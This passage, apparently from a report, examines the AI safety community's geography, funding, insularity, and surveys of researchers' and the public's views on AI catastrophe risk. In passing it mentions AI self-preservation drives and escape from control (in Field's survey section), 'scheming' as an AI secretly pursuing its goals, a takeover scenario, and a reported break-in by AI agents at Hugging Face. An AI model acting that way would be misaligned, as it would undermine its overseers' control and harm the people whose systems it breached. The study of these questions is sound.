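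Most countries are missing too. Only three respondents to LessWrong's survey lived in India. Nearly all the organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* are in North America or Europe, and none appears to be in Africa or Latin America. English-language forums and directories probably exaggerate this gap, because they easily miss people who work in other languages.

This is a particular problem for China, which develops some of the world's most capable models and has its own debate about AI safety. The list has at least five Chinese entries, including a research group at Peking University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance. Together they have the equivalent of about 45 full-time workers, or 4 percent of the total. The true number is probably much higher, since a search of LinkedIn and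 English-language team pages would find few Chinese researchers.

Some Chinese researchers also take part in the international debate. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That July, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI and invited two outside experts to speak, Zeng and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

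## How do networks, money and institutions shape the debate?

Networks and donors shape the debate on transformative AI mainly by determining who can take part full time. A student who worries about AI risk can find a reading group, a training fellowship, a grant and a job within a single community. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming have no comparable career path, and most of them argue their case alongside other work.

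### How the AI safety community recruits and spreads its ideas

The best-known study of this process is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, who were colleagues at Princeton. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge.

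In the podcast episode Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed explains that the team started from the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making body of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, to find out who does AI safety work. They then analysed four activities, which Princeton CITP lists in its summary of the research:

1. Online community-building: career advisers point people towards jobs in AI safety, and members discuss one another's ideas on forums without peer review.
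2. Forecasting: predictions of when powerful AI will arrive tell members how urgent the work is.
3. Research papers: authors turn the community's worries into technical problems, such as how to align an AI system with human values.
4. Prize competitions: organisers pay people to work on questions the organisers have chosen.

The study describes a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on forums. The student chooses freely at every step, but the same community recommends the book, gives the career advice and writes the papers. Ahmed found that recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and that they tended to read the same few books.

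Funding also spread the ideas to people outside the community. Interviewed in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed described computer science professors who used Future Fund money to take a term off teaching and thought of it as just another grant. Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in 2022. Ahmed had wondered whether the community might dissolve within a year, but by 2024 she thought it was bigger than ever.

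The study explains well how the ideas spread, but it looks closely at only one community. Most academic fields have a reading list, recruit students and give career advice, so the study can't show that AI safety is unusual. It also can't show whether the forecasts are right, because true and false beliefs can spread through the same channels. Ahmed isn't a neutral observer, since she once worked with the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, and regards much of the talk about AI risk as hype.

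Safety researchers have written few direct replies. When the abstract appeared on a forum that many of them read, one reader complained that they couldn't find its main point, and the thread soon turned to formatting. Other work from the field accepts part of the criticism, particularly that the field is insular.

### Who pays for AI safety work?

The largest known donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its main backers are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

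Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2025 would come to about $320,000 for each of the field's roughly 1,100 full-time workers, though grants also pay for things like computing power. It now tries to create organisations as well as support them, and its *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives.

Coefficient also funds global health on a large scale. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient and Good Ventures would give $4.5 billion over three years to programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends. That includes $1 billion in 2026, about as much as Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety.

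The number of donors has grown. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes how a "one-donor field" became an international one, as government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 and investors put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Coefficient Giving's recent growth may since have made philanthropy the larger source again. Coefficient also has more donors than before, and in 2025 it directed over $200 million from people other than Good Ventures, across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. But the same staff advise on this money and Good Ventures' money, so more donors need not mean more varied opinions about what to fund.

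Donor funding doesn't fully determine what researchers study. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, received 37 times as much scientific attention as expected from its roughly $1 million in grants. In AI governance, funding came before publications. However, grant records exclude what AI companies spend on their own research, and several of these companies work on interpretability.

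Safety donors also depend on the success of the companies they worry about. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. It also reports that the next wave of AI safety funding, up to $40 billion a year, depended on two AI companies selling shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, though not all of it will go to AI safety.

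Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value, and suspects that the major donors Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have invested heavily in AI. A donor with half their fortune in such companies would lose 40 percent of the whole fortune. Coefficient also has AI investments, and Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that some of the proceeds would pay for work on malaria.

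This is a conflict of interest, but donors have still paid for unwelcome scrutiny, such as Redwood's investigation of OpenAI. A safety group might criticise one company's conduct but hesitate to call for an end to the industry whose shares fund its salaries, and that hesitation would be harder to detect.

Donors pay for some of the news coverage too. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes one such programme by a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, an AI news outlet. Even so, Transformer published one of the most thorough critiques of the field, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which discloses the connection.

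### What AI companies pay for

AI companies have far more money than the donors. Transformer puts the computing cost of training a single leading model in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is comparable to everything Coefficient committed to AI safety that year.

Companies fund a minority of papers at leading AI conferences, but the papers they fund are more likely to be highly cited. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten of these conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10 percent of the papers, while public bodies and nonprofits funded 51 percent. Of the company-funded papers, 12 percent were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. The figures come from acknowledgements, so they probably understate company funding. Company-funded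 papers may also attract more citations because the researchers have better computers, so the gap doesn't prove that money buys influence.

Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59 percent of papers in leading journals that addressed AI's ethical and social effects had at least one author with financial ties to big technology companies.

Companies can also control what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers and blog posts, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. Researchers avoided projects they doubted they could publish. Another former researcher said it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. These accounts are anonymous and come from one company, but they describe a bias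 that readers of its published work couldn't see.

Groups that support AI safety now have large sums to spend on politics too. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) describe Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a US political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. It launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and aimed to discourage AI regulation. In its October 2026 filing, it reported no new donations for the quarter, while committees that support AI safety had become major political funders. Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, whose main funder has a stake in the subject, but the donation figures come from official filings.

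### From AI companies to evaluators and government

METR, which produced the best evidence that AI research has sped up, shows how closely these organisations are connected. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient and other organisations with ties to effective altruism. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Christiano later led safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while his spouse was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient.

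Such connections are hard to avoid, because few people outside the leading companies have worked closely with the most advanced models. The connections don't show that METR's estimates are wrong, but a second estimate from a group with different funders and professional backgrounds would be more useful than another from the same circle.

Donors also fund fellowships in the US Congress. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at Data & Society, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on them. Metcalf is a critic of these groups and gave no source for the figure. If each fellow costs $150,000 a year, $10 million would pay for about 67 fellows. One established route is TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices. A forum notice by dschwarz advertised its AI Safety Fellowship.

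Fellows can give legislators technical knowledge that their offices lack, but donors influence which subjects that knowledge covers. If donors pay for a specialist in catastrophic AI risk and nobody pays for one in workplace surveillance, the office will probably hear more about catastrophic risk, even if the fellow is scrupulously fair.

### The "San Francisco consensus"

In 2025 Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, coined the phrase "San Francisco consensus" for a belief he found common among people building AI in the city. They expected AI to take over most programming, begin to improve itself and become superintelligent within about six years.

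Many of these people share a belief and also socialise together. According to Transformer, almost any AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. Some live with, date and socialise online only with people from the same circle. These ties make it easy to share information but make agreement less informative. If ten friends adopt a forecast because one of them argued for it, a survey will record ten opinions based on one argument.

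Views on AI in San Francisco are too varied to call a consensus. Qureshi summarises an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, who reports on the city's AI subcultures and found a "fractured landscape". Some people are optimistic about humanity's future, some think nobody can stop the technology, and others fear a permanent underclass or hope to build humanity's successor. These people differ in their motives, though, and could all agree that superintelligence is close.

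### How separate are AI safety and AI ethics?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller measured this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), using 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used a keyword search and a language model to identify 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. About 45 percent contained only safety keywords, 46 percent only ethics keywords and 9.5 percent both.

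Roytburg and Miller then connected people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the sample. Of these connections, 83.1 percent were within the same community. With two groups of similar size, random pairing would give about 50 percent. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 89.7 percent.

The separation is clear, but it may be ordinary, since specialists in most subjects write mainly with each other. The study does not compare it with the separation between, say, researchers in computer vision and language processing. Just over half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both lists, so many people touch on both subjects even if they rarely work with the other community.

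The study also found that very few people connect the two groups. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. To see how much of this was due to the divide, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors:

| Measure | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
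| Chains between the groups that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains that pass through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Most of the dependence on a few people remains when the labels are assigned at random, so it is mainly a feature of the whole network, in which a few prolific authors connect everyone else. The last row is better evidence of a divide, since about a fifth fewer pairs are connected than expected by chance. The sample leaves out forums and company reports, where much AI safety research appears.

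Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that the boundary between the fields helps determine which researchers count as experts and take part in political discussions. They would define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include work on bias and privacy.

Policymakers have used "safety" in both senses. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covered discrimination, with a California bill about AI that could cause mass casualties or huge financial damage. The same AI model could be safe under one and unsafe under the other. A legislator who asks for "a safety expert" may therefore get very different advice depending on which community the expert comes from.

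### Is the AI safety community too insular?

Critics cite evidence that insularity harms the research. Specialists in language processing complain to the publication Transformer that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and so "reinvent" existing methods. Other researchers compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, when scientists read too much into the animals' behavior. They warn that most papers on scheming come from a small, close-knit group that already expects very powerful AI soon.

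Outside checks also seem rare. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 percent. Navaie was the only person to classify the papers and had no matching sample from the rest of AI, where independent checks may be just as rare. Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations.

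People who dissent can also suffer for it. Two researchers who published a critique of existential-risk research said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. People argued about, among other things, whether donors would refuse to fund the two researchers.

Defenders reply that outsiders ignored the subject for years. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Government research agencies had little interest in funding it, and researchers who expected powerful AI within a few years saw little point in waiting months for a journal or conference. Under those conditions, it was reasonable to build separate forums, training programmes and sources of money.

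That explains how the community became insular, but it is a weaker excuse now. Alignment has become a popular subject at universities, and applications to MATS, a training fellowship, grew about twentyfold in three years. The newcomers have also made the field more varied. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts a record number of new organisations in 2024, and most frontier AI safety papers from 2026 had no link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder.

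Members of the community also disagree on many questions. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Four thought progress would become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. Seven at least partly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two rejected it.

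McLean recruited only people who were at least partly convinced that AI is an existential risk, so although the interviewees disagreed widely about what the danger looks like, none disputed that there is one. "Being too insular" was among the mistakes they most often attributed to their own community. One criticism was that many people in AI safety had been too quick to dismiss AI ethicists. A reader replied that, by some accounts, ethicists had been uncooperative when alignment researchers approached them.

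The criticism that AI safety is insular is most convincing when it is about how the field checks its work. It is less convincing as a claim that everyone in the field thinks alike, and it doesn't show that a particular forecast is wrong.

### How other networks filter opinion

Critics of AI safety also filter which work gets published. Ahmed and colleagues' study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, which Metcalf edited with the sociologist Jenna Burrell. Burrell told Hendrix that a conference had rejected one of her papers, so she looked for other unpublished work about power in AI. The contributors then reviewed one another's papers. According to Metcalf, earlier reviewers had objected that some of the papers were too negative about the computing community or generalised too much about people.

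Metcalf blames the norms of computer science for these objections. He may be right, but some reviewers may have had good reasons to object, and the interview gives only the editors' side. Both communities found ways around conventional peer review. Safety researchers thought it was too slow, and the contributors to the special issue thought it was hostile to their subject.

*Abstracted Away* (2026) describes a similar experience. Its authors felt alienated in computing research and looked for "intellectually safe environments" for their criticism. They found one in a group at Stanford's Graduate School of Education, where a co-author led a discussion of a paper on eugenic ideas behind modern AI, from the same special issue. Members welcomed criticism of the values behind AI research, and the authors were struck by how positive the discussion felt. Groups like this help people develop unpopular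 ideas but are less good at finding mistakes in them, because someone who thought the paper was badly wrong would have little reason to come.

Universities once discouraged work on alignment by treating it as fringe, but incentives can now favor it. In 2024 the interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that student demand had drawn academics in language processing into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the step-by-step processes inside AI models. They explained its appeal: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

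## Do AI researchers at large agree with the best-known voices?

Most AI researchers think advanced AI has some chance of ending in catastrophe, but few call this their greatest worry. The best-known voices are much further apart. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

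Some warnings that make headlines are closer to ordinary opinion in the field. In September 2026, one of Anthropic's top researchers put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that in 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something comparably bad.

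### Two surveys with two different questions

In an October 2023 survey for AI Impacts, Grace and colleagues heard from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. One question was about how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was 16 percent because a minority gave very high figures.

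In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They received 3,718 written answers and sorted them into 51 categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4 percent.

Both results can be true of the same people. A researcher might think that AI has a 5 percent chance of wiping out humanity and a 90 percent chance of flooding elections with false information, and call the false information the bigger worry. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey that produced the 5 percent median answered this way, with 86 percent saying that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a larger share than for any other scenario on the list.

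When researchers can name only one worry, their second choice also goes unrecorded. If every researcher had ranked extinction second, it would have scored zero in the London survey.

The ranking also depends on how finely the researchers divided the answers. They counted alignment and control (4.0 percent), superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0) separately from existential risk. Together, the five categories make up at most 12 percent of answers, since one answer could fall into several, which is more than malicious use alone. But malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use together appeared in nearly 25 percent of answers, so broader categories would still rank concerns about the use of AI well ahead of concerns about losing control of it. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, warns in *Are AI researchers concerned about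 the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

The two results still seem odd together. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which ought to outweigh most other worries. Perhaps people worry about what is likely, near or within their control, and don't multiply probabilities by deaths. Or perhaps many respondents had never thought much about the probability before someone asked them for a number.

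### How soon, and how suddenly?

AI Impacts also asked about the intelligence explosion. Respondents read a short version of the argument, which says that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this was broadly correct, the same as in 2016 and 2022.

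Other questions asked what would follow once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people:

| After machines can do every task | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans | 10% | 60% |

The typical researcher therefore took the argument seriously but didn't expect a sudden leap. About 300 people answered each of these questions, and the median answers hardly moved over seven years, even though AI changed enormously in that time.

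Researchers' forecast for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which is still much later than the "San Francisco consensus" on superintelligence. Researchers in other surveys also doubted that existing methods would be enough. Only 27 percent of Field's respondents thought these methods could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

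Researchers can doubt the method and still believe that AGI will come eventually. In the London survey, 51 percent agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. That conclusion fits the worries respondents wrote down, but it fits less well with a majority that considers AGI inevitable. The survey did not define AGI, so some respondents may have had something fairly modest in mind.

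All these answers predate AI's mathematical breakthroughs of 2026. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" a year later.

### The dispute over the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read AI Impacts' survey questions and refused to answer them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines would outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

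The main extinction question asks only about "future AI advances" and doesn't include the assumption Dietterich objected to. Respondents who had to make that assumption gave a median of 5 percent for extremely bad outcomes, the same as on the main question, so the assumption can't account for much of the result.

Van Erven's complaint about vagueness is more serious. AI Impacts put three versions of the extinction question to different, randomly chosen respondents:

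| Cause of extinction or severe disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI advances in general, because the first is one form of the second. Respondents' median estimate was nevertheless higher for loss of control, probably because naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

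The forecasts of dates were even more sensitive to wording. Respondents collectively gave 2047 when asked when machines would be able to do every *task*, but 2116 when asked about every *occupation*. Grace and colleagues point out this discrepancy themselves and warn that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. The survey is good evidence that most of the field wouldn't dismiss the danger, but it gives little reason to think the risk is 5 percent rather than 1 or 20.

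O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They think forecasts present researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain and varied their views are. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, replies that policy already rests on guesses about the future. Grace adds that people used to claim nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, which a survey can refute even if all its numbers are rough.

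The London question has its own framing, because it asks respondents to pick one worry in a survey that also asked about responsibility, training data and public participation. Neither team asked a neutral question, and it is hard to say what a neutral question would be.

### Who didn't answer?

Most of the people either team contacted never replied. AI Impacts reports a response rate of 15 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent for the London survey, counting everyone who started it. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, puts the London rate at 4 percent, counting only the 4,260 surveys O'Donovan's team analysed out of 99,516 invitations. Completed surveys as a share of all addresses contacted were about 5 percent for London and 13 percent for AI Impacts.

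Even a 15 percent response rate leaves a lot of room for error. If half of those who responded gave extinction a chance of 5 percent or more, they make up only 7.5 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted. The true share could in principle be anything from 7.5 to 92.5 percent, depending on what the people who didn't respond think. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI hadn't bothered to open the survey.

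Self-selection can have a large effect when people know the subject in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before the event began, using almost the same extinction question that the AI researchers answered. The audience's median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times the researchers' median.

AI Impacts tried to prevent this. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50 or an equivalent reward. According to its *FAQ*, about 95 percent of those who answered a first question reached the end, which means few people left in protest when extinction came up. But about 15 percent of those who looked at the questions answered none, and some of them may have had the same reason as Dietterich.

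The team also looked up 369 respondents and 589 people who hadn't responded. Researchers in industry were 61 percent as likely to take part as the average person invited, women 66 percent, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69 percent. This partly supports Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who told Scientific American that such surveys attract junior people with less email to answer. But respondents' citation counts made no significant difference to their forecasts of human-level AI.

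Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm, yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent, the same as everyone else's. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but that match despite so little thought also supports Dietterich's doubt that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis.

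The London team did less to check for bias. It offered no payment, and it acknowledged self-selection in its paper but didn't compare respondents with non-respondents. Grace also complained that the team had chosen its own population and hadn't been transparent about it. O'Donovan and colleagues answer the second complaint in their March 2026 paper, where they explain that they drew names at random from researchers who had written AI papers posted to a large preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024. They say little else in reply. They call Grace's defence "interesting" in a footnote but still describe the AI Impacts survey as badly framed in the main text.

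Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts' sample left out the main conferences on AI ethics. AI Impacts had expanded from two conferences to six venues in 2023 and found very similar opinions in the larger group, but all six publish mainly technical work. The London sample included social scientists who study AI, but their answers aren't reported separately.

Critics also point to the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Grace answers that money for such work was easy to find, so there was little reason to please anyone, and that much of it was paid to respondents to reduce bias. A donor's interests could still affect which surveys exist, but they are less likely to explain the answers, many of which an alarmist would not have wanted. For example, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

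### Do sceptics simply not know the arguments?

Field surveyed experts to find out why they disagree. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. Their opinions formed two loose clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch them off. Others saw it as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

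The two sides overlap. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Many respondents didn't know basic ideas from AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the claim that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of the people familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 percent thought we could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

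Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the correlations are fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The strongest correlation in this part of the study, −0.30, was with the belief that we can always turn AI off, and it accounts for 9 percent.

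The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Ten of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field was doing the survey. They knew the terms and were far more worried than the others, so they alone could have produced much of the correlation.

Field also ran an experiment, which is better suited to separating cause from correlation. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, including one on AI alignment by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI misuse. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and no passage clearly raised concern more than the others.

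This is evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if somebody explained the argument to them. It isn't strong, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, and spending five minutes with an extract is very different from knowing a field.

### Which groups hold which opinions?

The differences between groups of researchers are mostly small. The largest is between people who expect AGI and people who don't:

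| Groups compared | What they answered | First group | Second group | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied in Asia / in North America or Europe | Median chance of extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
| Industry / academia | The same | 5% | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
| Had thought a lot / little about the issue | The same | 9% | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
| Think AGI is inevitable / don't | Worry most about existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
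| Think AGI is inevitable / don't | Worry most about hype | 2% | 10% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Women / men | Worry most about bias | 8% | 4% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Firms / other employers | Worry most about hype | 7% | 4% | O'Donovan and colleagues |

People who don't believe in AGI understandably don't worry about losing control of it. The belief and the worry may be two parts of one opinion, so one doesn't explain the other. Even among those who think AGI is inevitable, about 95 percent named something other than losing control of it.

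Forecast dates used to vary widely by region. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74. By 2023, the Asian group's forecast was only 11 years earlier than everyone else's. The surveys don't explain either gap, and the figures in the table don't adjust for other possible differences between the groups, such as age or specialism.

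People who had thought more about the subject were somewhat more concerned, but again the direction of causation is unclear, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. They also report a much larger gap, with 71 percent of people who had thought a lot giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, against 34 percent of people who had thought little. The 71 percent figure conflicts with another table in the same paper, which gives both groups a median of 5 percent for that outcome. If 71 percent of a group answer more than 10 percent, the group's median must be above 10 percent, so the two results can't both be right as printed.

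Working for a company makes less difference to researchers' views than one might expect. In the AI Impacts survey, industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes but no less worried about extinction. In the London survey, people in firms were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI, and also more likely to name jobs as their main worry (9 percent, against 7 percent elsewhere). People may choose employers that suit their opinions or adopt opinions that suit their employers, and a single survey can't show which.

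### Is fear of AI a male preoccupation?

Men make up most of the AI safety community, but surveys don't support the general claim that fear of AI is a male concern. In the AI Impacts survey, women were less inclined than men to predict either extremely good or extremely bad outcomes. In the London survey, women were more likely than men to worry about bias, and agreed more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups.

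Among the general public, women are warier of AI than men. When Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018, 47 percent of men and 35 percent of women supported developing AI. The Pew Research Center found a similar pattern among AI experts in a report published in 2025, with 63 percent of the men and 36 percent of the women expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

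The shortage of women in AI safety can't be due to women being unconcerned about AI. But a woman who opposes AI development may be thinking of jobs, surveillance or deepfakes rather than superintelligence.

### Researchers and the public

AI researchers are much more hopeful than the public about what AI will do for people. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics:

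| Opinion | AI researchers | British public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI can't have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

The researchers came from about 90 countries, but those in Britain gave broadly similar answers. The researchers and the public agreed much more about harms. Both groups' top three concerns were disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. The public was next most concerned about worse customer service, and the researchers about people spending less time with one another.

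Researchers can be hopeful about AI and still see dangers in it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Pew likewise found that experts were more optimistic than the public, but that both groups wanted more regulation.

In the United States, the idea that AI could destroy humanity has spread well beyond specialists. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of this. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 percent of adults thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In the polls that gave results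 by party, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances but feared for jobs.

Researchers may have moved in the same direction. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35 percent of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38 percent said faster progress would. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

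Some of the best-known voices and many of their less famous colleagues share a concern about self-improving AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that automated AI research would outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it down. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

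## Are the forecasts a religion, an ideology or a sales pitch?

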